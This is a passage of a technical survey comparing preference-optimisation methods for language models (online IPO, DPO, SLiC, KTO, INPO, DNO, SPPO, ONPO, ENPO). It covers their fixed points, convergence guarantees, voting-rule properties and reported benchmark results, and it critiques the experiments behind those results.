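Zhou and colleagues first compared the methods on random games with ten responses, exact win rates and a separate logit for each response. EGPO's duality gap fell exponentially, consistent with the theorem. Mirror descent did about as well at larger values of β, which surprised them because they knew only of the guarantee for averages. But all their step sizes satisfy Sokota and colleagues' condition, so the result is expected.

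On-policy IPO did not converge exponentially in these tests, although it has the same fixed point and used exact win rates, so sampling the pairs on-policy was enough to slow it down. Nash-MD-PG, which also updates responses in proportion to how often the policy produces them, converged only when β was large.

Nash-MD levelled off at a higher gap. Zhou and colleagues take this to confirm the floor in Munos and colleagues' theorem, but the theorem mixes in the reference policy with weight ηβ, which was at most 0.01 in these games, while the test used 0.125 throughout. With that larger weight, the fixed point is a best response to a noticeably different opponent, so Nash-MD would miss the equilibrium even with infinitely small steps.

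### Tests on a language model

The Gemma experiment mentioned in the previous section compared six methods. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one model as the preference model and another as the reference policy. They then trained a policy with each method for ten epochs at β = 0.1, using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives the win rates, in percent, of each method's best checkpoint. "MPO" is the method of *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, which builds on magnetic mirror descent.

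| Method | Win rate against the reference policy | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4 | – |
| Nash-MD with uniform pairs | 72.9 | 54.2 |
| Uniform-pair IPO (mirror descent) | 72.8 | 57.2 |
| MPO | 71.9 | 52.1 |
| On-policy IPO | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2 | 73.6 |

The ranking agrees with the theory in that EGPO came first and the methods with uniform pairs beat their on-policy counterparts. Training all methods for the same number of epochs did not favour EGPO, since it uses two iterations per update. But each method was run only once and evaluated on only 100 prompts, with ten responses to each, so EGPO's narrow leads over MPO and Nash-MD could easily change in another run. The same preference model also supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well each method optimised for that model's preferences, not whether people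 would prefer the answers.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that MPO beat Nash-MD directly despite a slightly lower win rate against the reference policy, which they interpret as non-transitive preference. Both models beat the reference, however, so the results don't form a cycle. This pattern can occur even when Bradley-Terry holds for individual responses. A model that usually gives slightly better answers but occasionally gives a terrible one can beat a more consistent model in most direct comparisons and still have a lower win rate than that model against a weak opponent.

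### How the experiment imitated uniform sampling

Uniformly sampled pairs would be useless for text because nearly every string of tokens is nonsense. Zhou and colleagues wanted to sample uniformly from only the meaningful responses, but no simple procedure does this, so they sampled from the current policy with two changes. They restricted each position to the model's ten most likely tokens (top-k sampling with k = 10) and flattened the probabilities of those ten with a sampling temperature of 2. This temperature, which is unrelated to β, replaces each token probability with its square root and then normalises the results.

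Sampling at temperature 2 is more varied than ordinary sampling but far from uniform. Suppose that at each position the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. At temperature 2 these become 0.75 and 0.25. At the experiment's limit of 64 tokens, a response made of the likelier tokens is still about 10³⁰ times as probable as one made of the less likely tokens, whereas uniform sampling would make them equally probable.

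If ν is this flattened distribution, the gradient for a response is proportional to ν(y), so the update is no longer mirror descent and the convergence rates above do not apply. With exact win rates and separate logits, the equilibrium would still be the only fixed point if ν gave every response some probability. The top-k restriction breaks this condition, because a response never appears in a pair if any of its tokens is outside the model's top ten at that position. No comparison then corrects that response's probability directly.

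The exact learning rate, ηβK/4, also depends on K, the number of possible responses. Nobody knows how many meaningful texts there are, so in practice developers tune the learning rate instead.

These departures make the gap between uniform-pair and on-policy IPO harder to interpret. The uniform-pair version trained on more varied responses, which may help whether or not the update resembles mirror descent. Running on-policy IPO on the flattened samples, and using them as opponents too, would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include that run.

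### Risk-sensitive preference games

The generalised loss specifies the opponent separately, so a developer can also change how it summarises results against that opponent. Horwitz and colleagues do this by replacing p(y ≻ μ) with the risk measure described earlier. One version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst quarter. Another, entropic risk, counts every outcome but gives bad ones exponentially more weight. The gradient keeps the form 2Σδ, with the risk-adjusted win rate inside δ, so the choice of pairs has the same effect as before.

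Convergence becomes harder because the adjusted payoffs are no longer linear in the opponent's policy. Horwitz and colleagues prove that extragradient training converges exponentially when β is more than twice a measure of this distortion. Estimates of risk from a few responses are also usually biased. With m opponent responses per estimate, the bias is at most of order 1/m, and further training does not remove it. Horwitz and colleagues therefore keep a running estimate of the bias and subtract it from the gradient. In a simulated game with m = 15, this correction cut the final squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

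They also retrained EGPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, which gives a second comparison between extragradient and one-step training. An answer won only if one model judged it better than the opponent's and another judged it less harmful. The table shows the average win rate, in percent, on the worst eighth of 100 prompts in each group. In the "conflict" group, the more helpful answer was not the safer one.

| Training | Random prompts | Conflict | Severe harm | Low-severity harm |
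|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step online IPO | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Nash-MD | 22.9 | 28.0 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
| EGPO, retrained | 27.9 | 32.4 | 54.9 | 41.2 |
| One-step IPO with entropic risk | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |

EGPO shows no clear gain over one-step IPO here. Its lead on random prompts is far smaller than the reported uncertainty of 8 to 12 points, and it trails in the other three groups. The test measures performance on the hardest prompts rather than distance from the equilibrium, so it does not contradict the convergence theory. But the result suggests that faster convergence in small games may bring little practical benefit.

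Entropic risk improved the results in all four groups, though several of the gains are within the uncertainty. The models without a risk measure were apparently trained on one opponent response per pair, but a risk measure needs several to have any effect. Some of the improvement may therefore come from less noisy targets.

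## Why online DPO, SLiC and KTO solve a different problem

Sampling responses from the current policy turns IPO into self-play, but doing the same with DPO, SLiC or KTO does not give a method for finding the regularised equilibrium, because their gradients lack the game's KL penalty.

### The first step is still self-play

As before, s(y) is log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), h(y) is ∇ log π(y), and both responses in a pair are independent draws from the current policy under a stop-gradient. At the start of training every margin is zero, so a loss f(βρ) pushes equally hard on every pair. Its average gradient is

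4β f'(0) E[h(y) p(y ≻ π)].

Since f'(0) is negative, a descent step from π_ref follows the self-play direction. The KL penalty has zero gradient at π_ref, so it does not affect this first step. This holds for IPO, DPO and SLiC. It also holds for KTO, whatever its weights, if its labels for single responses come from comparing two responses of the current policy.

If π_ref were reset to the current policy before every gradient step, the two would be equal at each step, and all four losses would give self-play updates in the game without penalties. With a fixed reference policy, their updates differ after the first step.

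### What DPO subtracts from the win rate

Let p̂(y ≻ y') = σ(β(s(y) − s(y'))) be the preference that the policy's implicit rewards imply. The average gradient of online DPO is

−2β E[h(y) (p(y ≻ π) − p̂(y ≻ π))],

while the self-play direction is

E[h(y) (p(y ≻ π) − β s(y))].

Self-play and online DPO both contain the true win rate, but self-play subtracts the implicit reward from it, while online DPO subtracts the implied win rate. In the IPO proof, the derivative of the square is linear in the margin, so averaging over opponents leaves β s(y) and a constant that vanishes. The logistic function is nonlinear, so its average does not separate in this way. It is also bounded, so the implied win rate cannot exceed 1 however far the policy has moved from π_ref, whereas the implicit reward can keep growing.

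Online DPO can settle at a policy that gives every response some probability only if the true and implied win rates agree for every response. At the regularised equilibrium π_eq, β s(y) equals p(y ≻ π_eq) plus a constant. Substituting this gives the condition in Lemma F.5 of Calandriello and colleagues: the equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO if and only if, for every y,

p(y ≻ π_eq) = E[σ(p(y ≻ π_eq) − p(y' ≻ π_eq))], with y' drawn from π_eq.

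Their Theorem F.6 shows that no problem with two responses meets this condition unless raters are evenly split. Write p for p(A ≻ B). A's win rate exceeds B's by p − ½ against any opponent, so the condition reduces to

p = σ(p − ½).

At p = 0.8 the right side is 0.57. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, while the left side has a slope of 1, so the two sides are equal only at p = ½. The published proof wrongly puts σ(ε) below ½ for positive ε, but the bound on the slope repairs the proof.

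For more responses, Calandriello and colleagues say only that the condition seems difficult to satisfy. The same bound settles the matter. Let M be the highest win rate of any response against π_eq. For that response, every argument of σ in the condition is zero or positive, and there σ(x) ≤ ½ + x/4. The average win rate against π_eq is ½, so

M − ½ ≤ ¼ (M − ½).

This forces M to be ½, so every response must win half its comparisons. The equilibrium equation then gives π_eq = π_ref. At a shared β, the two methods therefore agree only when the reference policy is already the equilibrium.

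The cycle example with its uniform reference is such a case, but only because it is symmetric. The agreement disappears with an uneven reference. If π_ref gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and β = 1, the equilibrium is about (0.50, 0.23, 0.27). Online DPO has a stationary point at exactly (4/9, 2/9, 3/9), which shifts more probability than the equilibrium does to C, the response that beats A, the most common one.

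### The target of online DPO

Under Bradley-Terry, online DPO keeps the optimum of RLHF, as Calandriello and colleagues prove in Theorem F.7. The offline DPO optimum is the same for every data policy μ, so it is also the optimum when μ happens to be that policy itself. (The theorem as printed says "offline IPO" at one point, where the proof treats offline DPO. For IPO the claim would be false.)

Chen and colleagues prove a converse, that the DPO optimum is independent of μ only if Bradley-Terry holds exactly. If nearly all the data consist of two responses, DPO must match the true preference between them. A policy that is optimal for every μ must therefore match the true preference for every pair, so its implicit rewards form a Bradley-Terry model of the preferences. Fresh sampling does not change DPO's target when Bradley-Terry holds. Otherwise the target changes with the policy, but it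 still isn't the regularised equilibrium at the same β, except in the trivial case.

In the pair example, online DPO therefore settles at the same margin as offline DPO, 1.386/β, while the equilibrium margin is 0.3/β. Running DPO at 4.62 times the temperature would make the two agree on this pair. But developers normally train on many prompts with one β, and the required ratio is

log(p / (1 − p)) / (p − ½),

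which depends on the size of the majority. No single temperature works for two prompts with different majorities.

### An approximation for nearly even preferences

When the differences in implicit reward are small, σ(x) is close to ½ + x/4. The implied win rate is then approximately (β/4) s(y) plus a constant, and the stationarity condition of online DPO becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π) / (β/4)).

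This is the equilibrium equation at temperature β/4. It is the online counterpart of the fixed-data rule that DPO at β behaves like IPO at β/4.

The table shows how quickly the approximation deteriorates for two responses. Margins are in units of 1/β, where β is DPO's temperature.

| Share preferring A | Online DPO at β | Equilibrium at β/4 | Excess margin of DPO | Temperature ratio for an exact match |
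|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.400 | 1.4% | 4.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 1.200 | 16% | 4.62 |
| 0.95 | 2.944 | 1.800 | 64% | 6.54 |

With a uniform reference and β = 1, if 60% of people prefer A, its probability is 0.60 both under DPO and at the equilibrium. If 95% prefer A, its probability is 0.95 under DPO and 0.86 at the equilibrium. If everyone prefers A, the margin is 2/β at the equilibrium and unbounded under DPO.

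The factor of four also appears when a developer repeatedly samples from the latest policy and retrains to the exact optimum. In the cycle example, IPO needed a β above about 0.17 to converge under this procedure. The condition that Chen and colleagues derive puts the threshold for DPO at about 0.69. At β = 0.5, starting near the uniform policy, IPO converges to it while DPO keeps circling it, even though both have the same fixed point. Small gradient steps change the policy less than full rounds of retraining, but the pull towards the uniform policy is still only a quarter as strong under DPO as under IPO.

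In Calandriello and colleagues' summarisation experiment, online IPO and online DPO performed similarly when the temperature β was small, but IPO's win rate fell much faster when β was large. This is loosely consistent with IPO restraining the policy about as strongly as DPO does at four times the temperature.

The quality of the approximation matters in practice because some methods meant to find an equilibrium also use the DPO loss. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* points out that the practical version of one such method, Direct Nash Optimization, uses the DPO objective as an approximation and amounts to online DPO.

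### DPO and the equilibrium as voting rules

The two targets also differ in how they combine conflicting opinions. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) treats DPO on fixed data and the regularised equilibrium as voting rules that take a reference policy and a set of rankings and return a new policy. DPO multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the rankings, whereas at the equilibrium the factor also depends on the new policy, through its win rates.

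This difference matters when training has several stages. Suppose a developer trains on one group of raters, then uses the result as the reference policy for a second group. The order of the groups can change the final policy under the equilibrium rule, but not under DPO, where the two factors multiply. Holliday and colleagues tested this on CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of rankings, each covering four answers to a prompt. At β = 0.01, in about a fifth of the sets, they could split the raters so that the order noticeably changed the result. The median change in those sets moved at least 35% of the probability. In one case, with Mistral Nemo as the reference, one order put nearly all the probability on the second answer and the other put it on the fourth.

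The equilibrium can also fail monotonicity, which requires that a response not lose probability when a rater moves it up. DPO always meets this requirement, but the equilibrium meets it for every possible set of rankings only if β is at least 1/8, or 3/8 if raters may leave some comparisons out. Munos and colleagues reported results at β = 0.008, far below either bound. With Qwen2.5-7B as the reference and β = 0.01, moving an answer up in one rater's ranking cut its probability from 0.59 to 0.45. Such failures were uncommon, occurring in about 5% of the sets of rankings in which a single rater could make a noticeable difference, and in none at β = 0.1.

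DPO and the equilibrium share a defect. Adding a rater who ranks an answer first can make that answer less likely. In one CoVal example at β = 0.1, the answer's probability fell from 0.87 to 0.27. Holliday and colleagues trained real models on such rankings. The DPO models closely matched the formula and reproduced nearly all of these failures. Nash-MD mostly matched the predicted equilibrium but sometimes missed it badly, for example when the favoured answer had almost no probability under the reference policy.

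### SLiC has no penalty near the reference

The normalised hinge loss does not allow even an approximate link to the regularised game. As long as βρ is between −1 and 1, the expected loss on a pair is

1 − (2p(y ≻ y') − 1) β(s(y) − s(y')),

which is a straight line in the margin. While every pair is in this range, the average gradient of online SLiC is exactly −4β E[h(y) p(y ≻ π)]. This is self-play without any KL penalty. The loss begins to resist only when a margin reaches 1/β.

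At the regularised equilibrium for the same β, differences in implicit reward equal differences in win rate. These are below 1, so the equilibrium lies inside the straight region, and online SLiC moves away from it unless every response wins half the time. As with DPO, this happens only if the equilibrium is the reference policy.

Tang and colleagues compare losses with IPO using an expansion that depends on the curvature f''(0), and they note that it does not work for SLiC. SLiC's hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so their formula for the matching IPO temperature gives zero, which again means no penalty.

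In the pair example, SLiC settles at a margin of 1/β for any majority short of unanimity, whereas the equilibrium margin is proportional to p − ½. To match the equilibrium, SLiC's temperature would have to be multiplied by 2.2 at p = 0.95, 3.3 at p = 0.8 and 10 at p = 0.6. This multiple grows without limit as raters approach an even split, where DPO's approximation is most accurate.

In the cycle example, the uniform policy is a stationary point of online SLiC, but a policy that starts slightly away from uniform circles around that point, as in any self-play without a penalty.

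### KTO multiplies where the game subtracts

There appears to be no published proof that KTO is equivalent to an update in the preference game. Zhou and colleagues' table of convergence guarantees for game-solving methods does not include KTO, DPO or SLiC.

The closest that KTO can come to the game is with labels from fresh comparisons. Let the current policy produce two responses, and mark the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. With both weights equal to 1, the average gradient for each labelled response is

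−β E[h(y) σ'(β s(y) − βz₀) (2p(y ≻ π) − 1)],

where σ' is the slope of the logistic function and z₀ is KTO's reference point under its usual stop-gradient. The true win rate is there, as in self-play. But the IPO proof also needs a separate term in the log-ratios, from which the preference drops out to leave a pure penalty. KTO's log-ratio appears only inside a positive factor that multiplies the preference. The factor can weaken the push on a response, but it cannot reverse it.

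This version of KTO can settle only where its gradient is zero. With a separate logit for each response, this requires the product of the slope and 2p(y ≻ π) − 1 to be the same for every response that the policy can give. The slope is always positive and 2p(y ≻ π) − 1 averages to zero over the policy's responses, so the product must be zero for each of them. A stationary policy that gives every response positive probability therefore wins exactly half its comparisons against each response, which makes it an equilibrium of the game without penalties, whatever β and π_ref are.

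In the pair example, no such policy exists, and training keeps raising the probability of A. In the cycle example, the uniform policy qualifies, but KTO circles around it, as SLiC does. Even in the cycle example, KTO is not ordinary self-play in the unpenalised game, because the slope rescales the push on each response by a different amount.

With real thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, the connection to a game disappears. A rater marks a response desirable with a probability that does not depend on what else the policy might have said, so there is no opponent, and the antisymmetry that the IPO proof relies on does not apply. Three such probabilities, one each for A, B and C, cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

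*Multi-agent KTO* (2025) applies the ordinary KTO loss to models that play a language game with several participants. The researchers decide by hand which behaviours count as desirable, and the model is trained on those labels. The game supplies the situations, but unlike a game-theoretic update, the KTO update has no opposing policy.

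## Methods that fit each mirror-descent step by regression

Online IPO draws new responses at every gradient step. A developer can instead work in rounds. In each round, they freeze the current policy π_t, sample a batch of responses from it, compare the responses with a preference model, and train on that batch until the new policy matches the result of a mirror-descent step from π_t. Each round is an ordinary offline training run with a known target. Several methods published since 2024 work this way, and their losses are IPO or DPO with the previous policy as the reference.

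### The target of a round

A mirror-descent step adds η times each response's win rate to its log-probability and renormalises. Without a KL penalty this gives

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η p(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t,

where Z_t is the average of exp(η p(y ≻ π_t)) over responses from π_t. Subtracting the same equation for another response y' removes Z_t. The log-ratio margin of y over y', measured from π_t, should therefore be

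η (p(y ≻ π_t) − p(y' ≻ π_t)).

In the pair example, where 80% of raters prefer A to B, the target is 0.3η. Adding a KL penalty leaves the target unchanged, but the margin is measured relative to the mixture m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ), which Nash-MD uses as the opponent.

Offline IPO's optimal margin has the same form, so a mirror-descent step solves an offline IPO problem with reference policy m_t, data policy π_t and temperature 1/η.

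### INPO and the squared pairwise loss

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO) solves this problem by minimising the average of (h − η/2)², where h is the winner's margin over the loser, measured from m_t, and η is the step size (the reciprocal of the paper's η). As in IPO, the labels replace the win rates. If both responses are drawn independently from π_t, the mirror-descent step is the unique minimiser among policies that can produce the same responses as π_ref. Drawing the pairs from m_t would give the Nash-MD step instead.

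The paper also proves that the final policy's KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium falls at a rate of 1/T, provided all log-ratios to π_ref stay within some bound B. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this condition. For exact steps that start from π_ref, the condition holds with B = 1/β if ηβ ≤ 1. Each step replaces the margin between two responses' log-ratios with a weighted average of the old margin and the responses' difference in win rate divided by β. The margin starts at zero and the second term is never larger than 1/β, so the margin also stays within 1/β. Since probabilities sum to one, the log-ratios cannot all be positive or all negative, so each lies within 1/β of zero. This bound is not guaranteed for a network that only approximates the steps.

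The experiments do not meet the sampling condition, because the researchers generated eight responses for each prompt and trained on the best against the worst. Suppose that all raters agree on one ranking of many responses, so that a response's win rate is its position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The mirror-descent step should raise log-probabilities in proportion to that position. But a policy that raises the probability of every response in the better half by the same large factor fits the best-versus-worst pairs almost perfectly. It fails to fit a pair only when all eight samples fall in the same half, which happens for one prompt in 128. The correct step has a loss about 48 times as high on these pairs. Training on them therefore teaches the policy to separate good responses from bad ones, but much less about differences among the good ones.

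In 2024, three rounds of INPO raised a Llama-3-8B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 16.0% to 42.6%. This score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Removing the KL penalty lowered it by only one point.

### DNO and the logistic loss

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) fits the same target with a logistic loss. Its method, DNO, predicts a probability of σ(margin/η) for each pair and uses σ(p(y ≻ π_t) − p(y' ≻ π_t)) as the label. In the pair example, the label is σ(0.3), or 0.57, although 80% of raters prefer A. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label, so the fitted margin is 0.3η, which matches the target. If the labels were the raters' votes, the margin would be 1.39η, the same distortion that makes online DPO's solution differ from the equilibrium.

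The policy that minimises DNO's loss is the exact mirror-descent step for any source of pairs that covers all the responses, if the developer knows the win rates. Rosset and colleagues assume that the network can represent this step, and they bound the squared distance between it and the fitted policy. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of pairs and grows when the pairs cover the relevant responses poorly.

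They also show that each exact step beats the policy before it:

p(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ ½ + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η.

DNO's game has no KL penalty, however, so the policy can still drift away from the equilibrium, as in the cycle example.

The practical version, DNO-Prct, avoids estimating win rates. A model scores several samples from π_t together with a response from a stronger teacher model. The developer keeps the pairs with a large gap in score and trains on them with the DPO loss, using π_t as the reference policy. The argument for this is that multiplying the win-rate differences and 1/η by a large constant leaves the target policy unchanged and pushes the labels close to 1. With a constant of 20, the label in the pair example is σ(6), or 0.998, and the optimal margin is still 0.3η. But the DPO loss uses a label of exactly 1, which makes the margin grow for as long as training lasts. The minimiser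 of DNO-Prct is therefore not generally near the mirror-descent step, and how far the policy moves depends largely on the length of training.

In 2024, DNO-Prct raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7% to 33%. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented it and reported further runs from 2024. Against GPT-4o, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.7% to 45.3% and that of Mistral 7B from 6.8% to 18.4%. Removing either the teacher's responses or the pairs from earlier rounds lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, so the teacher mattered a lot even though the game does not need one. Changing the required gap in score from 1 to 5 had little effect, moving the result by at most 2.4 points, although the theoretical argument relies on large gaps. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was both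 the teacher and the judge in the main runs, which may inflate the gains.

### SPPO and the normalising constant

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fit each response separately. Their method, SPPO, minimises the average over responses from π_t of

(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(p̂(y ≻ π_t) − ½))²,

where p̂ is an estimate of the win rate from a few sampled opponents. The game has no KL penalty. A single response gives nothing to cancel log Z_t against, so SPPO replaces it with η/2.

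Responses from π_t win half the time on average against π_t, so η/2 is accurate when η is small, and the error grows with η². In the pair example with a uniform π_t and η = 10, the mirror-descent step gives A a probability of 0.95, while the SPPO loss has its minimum at 0.90.

The experiments used η = 1,000. An appendix to the paper considers a strict ranking of many responses, for which log Z_t is about 993 instead of 500. The exact step would then raise the best response's log-probability by about 7, whereas SPPO's target is a rise of 500. That can be impossible. A response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a log-probability of −107, so it can rise by at most 107. Wu and colleagues chose η/2 because it is correct when preferences are as disordered as coin flips, and they argue that the constant need not be exact because it only serves to reduce noise. Their argument holds for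 the first gradient step in a round, where any constant averages out, but not for the minimiser.

Their convergence theorem uses the exact constant and shows convergence only for the average of all the policies, at a rate of 1/√T. At η = 1,000 the inequality behind it is almost uninformative, since its lower bound on the averaged policy's win rate against the strongest opponent is at most 0.05%.

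SPPO still did well in 2024, when three rounds raised Mistral-7B-Instruct from 17.1% to 28.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 22.3% for repeated DPO and 20.1% for repeated IPO. But the small preference model that supplied the labels ranked the final IPO model above the SPPO one. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited that model's bias toward long answers, since IPO's answers averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's averaged 2,163.

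A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts the target according to how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning. Because the adjustment varies between pairs, the fitted step is generally no longer a mirror-descent step of the original game.

### ONPO and optimistic steps

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, use regression to fit the steps of optimistic multiplicative weights, the look-ahead method from the previous discussion of sampling schemes. In each round their method, ONPO, updates an auxiliary policy with the win rates against π_t, then applies the same win rates once more to obtain π_{t+1}. Eliminating the auxiliary policy gives

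log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η [2p(y ≻ π_t) − p(y ≻ π_{t−1})] + constant,

so the update extrapolates the latest change in the win rates.

Both updates use INPO's squared loss with a target of η/2 and pairs from π_t, but the first measures the margin from the old auxiliary policy and the second from the new one. Under the same sampling condition as for INPO, minimising each loss gives the exact update. For the game without a KL penalty, Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the averaged policy falls at a rate of 1/T, compared with 1/√T for ordinary mirror descent. The theorem requires η ≤ ½, but the experiments used values of about 67 to 200.

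| Method | Loss | When the minimiser is the intended step |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Squared, pairwise, target η/2 | Both responses are independent draws from π_t |
| DNO | Logistic, pairwise, softened labels | Win rates are exact and the pairs cover all responses |
| DNO-Prct | DPO with π_t as reference | Not in general |
| SPPO | Squared, one response at a time | log Z_t equals η/2 and win rates are exact; nearly so for small η |
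| ONPO | Two squared pairwise fits per round | Both responses are independent draws from π_t |

All of these conditions also assume unlimited data and a policy that can represent the step.

Two papers with the same first author compared the methods on a Llama-3-8B SFT model, using the same preference model as the labeller. The table shows each method's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

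| Method | INPO paper (2024) | ONPO paper (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO | 28.5 | 28.3 |
| SPPO | 32.8 | 38.5 |
| INPO | 42.6 | 44.2 |
| ONPO | – | 48.6 |

SPPO's score differs by 5.7 points between the papers, which is more than ONPO's lead over INPO. INPO was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard, at 37.0% to 36.4%. ONPO led by more on Mistral-7B, at 42.8% to 35.3%, but it also trains twice per round. The benchmark can be gamed. Tsai and colleagues cite a study in which a model that gave the same crafted reply to every prompt scored 86.5%.

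### Several opponents

Multiplayer Nash preference optimisation (MNPO) extends these methods to several opponents, which can be earlier policies or different models (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*). If the payoff is the average win rate over the opponents, the regression target is still η times a difference in win rate, but now against a mixture of the opponents. A squared loss without win rates is then exact only if both responses in each pair come from that mixture. The choice of opponents also affects which policy training can converge to. Earlier versions of the policy converge along with it, but a fixed outside model stays in the mixture and pulls the result towards a best response to that model, as a fixed dataset does in offline IPO.

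### When a round ends before the minimum

Zhou and colleagues object to the whole approach because developers can run only a few gradient steps per round, so the fitted policy never reaches the minimum and errors build up from round to round. EGPO's direct gradient steps avoid this problem. The convergence theorems for INPO, SPPO and ONPO do not address the objection, because they assume every step is exact. Rosset and colleagues allow for limited data and expect the resulting errors to add to the convergence bound, but they too assume that training finds the minimum of the loss. They also criticize the alternative, arguing that a single gradient step of an online method may approximate the target poorly.

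Stopping a round before the regression has converged can be harmless. If training moves every log-probability the same fraction γ of the way to its target, the result is an exact mirror-descent step with step size γη. Gradient descent, however, moves the log-probabilities of rare responses more slowly than those of common ones. If training stops after a single gradient step on independent pairs, the average INPO update is 4η times the self-play direction, which makes it an online IPO step. INPO therefore falls between online IPO and mirror descent, depending on the amount of training per round. Both have the regularised equilibrium as their fixed point, where the policy already fits its regression target.

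Errors that persist at the equilibrium, such as those from selected pairs or a poor preference model, do more damage. Suppose each round leaves every log-probability within ε of its exact value. INPO's bound on the KL divergence then rises by up to ε per round, but the penalty multiplies old errors by 1 − ηβ each round, so the total stays below ε/(ηβ). In the INPO experiments ηβ was one third, so the limit was 3ε. In plain mirror descent, which has no penalty, the same reasoning shows that these errors add at most ε/η to an opponent's possible advantage over the averaged policy, however many rounds there are.

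In practice, ε may be large. INPO's experiments used η = 200, so the target margin was 100 and a complete fit would change the odds between winner and loser by a factor of e^100. If training stops far short of that target, the learning rate and the number of updates determine much of the actual step size.

### Exploration

Exact fitting would not help with responses that never appear in the data. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO stays a constant distance from the equilibrium until its sample count is exponential in 1/β. At β = 0.01, it fails with 90% probability if it has fewer than about 1.8 billion samples. INPO learns only from its own samples, which almost never include the responses that would expose the policy's weakness.

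Their remedy, ENPO, adds a supervised term on the policy's own recent responses, which keeps each new policy close to the last one. It also uses an "explorer" policy to supply one response in each pair, chosen where the existing data leave the new policy most uncertain. Since these pairs do not come from π_t, ENPO must estimate win rates explicitly, using extra comparisons against samples from π_t. Nan and colleagues prove that its regret, the accumulated shortfall over T rounds, grows roughly as √T with no exponential dependence on 1/β. The proof assumes exact optimisation in every round and batches that grow quickly.

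The version for language models, DENPO, takes a few gradient steps per round and replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes less compute, so the theorem does not apply to it. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, judged by GPT-4o mini, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after three rounds, averaged over three training runs. The untrained model scored 34.8%.

| Step size η | INPO | DENPO |
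|---|---|---|
| 133 | 53.7 | 52.0 |
| 267 | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| 533 | 46.3 | 57.6 |
| 1,067 | 30.2 | 58.3 |

INPO fell below the starting model at the largest step size, where DENPO did best. The researchers also reduced β from 0.0025 to 0.000625 between the first and last rows, so a weaker penalty may have contributed to INPO's drop. INPO trained on pairs selected for a large gap in reward, while DENPO used one unselected pair per prompt and estimated win rates from four further responses. DENPO's advantage at large step sizes could come from more accurate targets or from the supervised term as well as from exploration. In the ENPO theorem, the step size is about 2β, or 0.00125 in the last row, which is nearly a million times smaller than the one that worked best.

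## What a fixed dataset and a neural network change

The equivalences described earlier assume that the data contain every response, that the policy can be any distribution, and that training reaches the minimum of the loss. A fixed dataset violates the first assumption, a neural network violates the second, and developers usually stop training before the minimum. Most of the resulting failures affect DPO, IPO and SLiC in much the same way, so these methods remain similar to each other but differ more from RLHF and the preference game.

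### A squared penalty in place of KL

RLHF and self-play subtract β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which they measure on the policy's own responses. An offline loss never samples from the policy, so only the shape of f on the dataset's pairs can hold the policy back. In their GPO paper, Tang and colleagues expand the loss around a margin of zero:

E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f'(0) β E[ρ] + ½ f''(0) β² E[ρ²].

Since f'(0) is negative, the second term rewards a larger margin for the winner, while the third penalises margins in either direction. Near the reference policy, every smooth loss in the family therefore combines a reward for the margin with a squared penalty on it, as IPO does, but the hinge loss has no such penalty.

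If both responses are drawn independently from μ, the average of ½ρ² is the variance of s(y) = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) under μ. The KL divergence is the mean of s(y) under π. Two policies over A, B and C, with a uniform reference policy, illustrate how different the variance and the KL divergence can be.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Data policy | Average of ½ρ² | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, two in a billion | Uniform | 83 | 0.41 |
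| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | Half A, half B | 0 | 0.99 |

In the first row, the policy has almost stopped giving C. This barely affects the KL divergence, which weights each response by how often the policy gives it, but the squared penalty grows without limit as C's probability approaches zero. In the second row, nearly all the probability has moved to C. The probabilities of A and B have fallen by the same factor, so their margin is zero, and so is the penalty.

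The gradients of the two penalties are proportional when the pairs come from the current policy under a stop-gradient. The gradient of the average of ½ρ² is then 2E[h(y) s(y)], with h(y) = ∇ log π(y) as before. This is twice the gradient of the KL divergence, though the GPO paper omits the factor of two. Online IPO gets its KL penalty from this step. With fixed data, the gradients match only approximately, and only if the data come from π_ref and the policy is still close to it.

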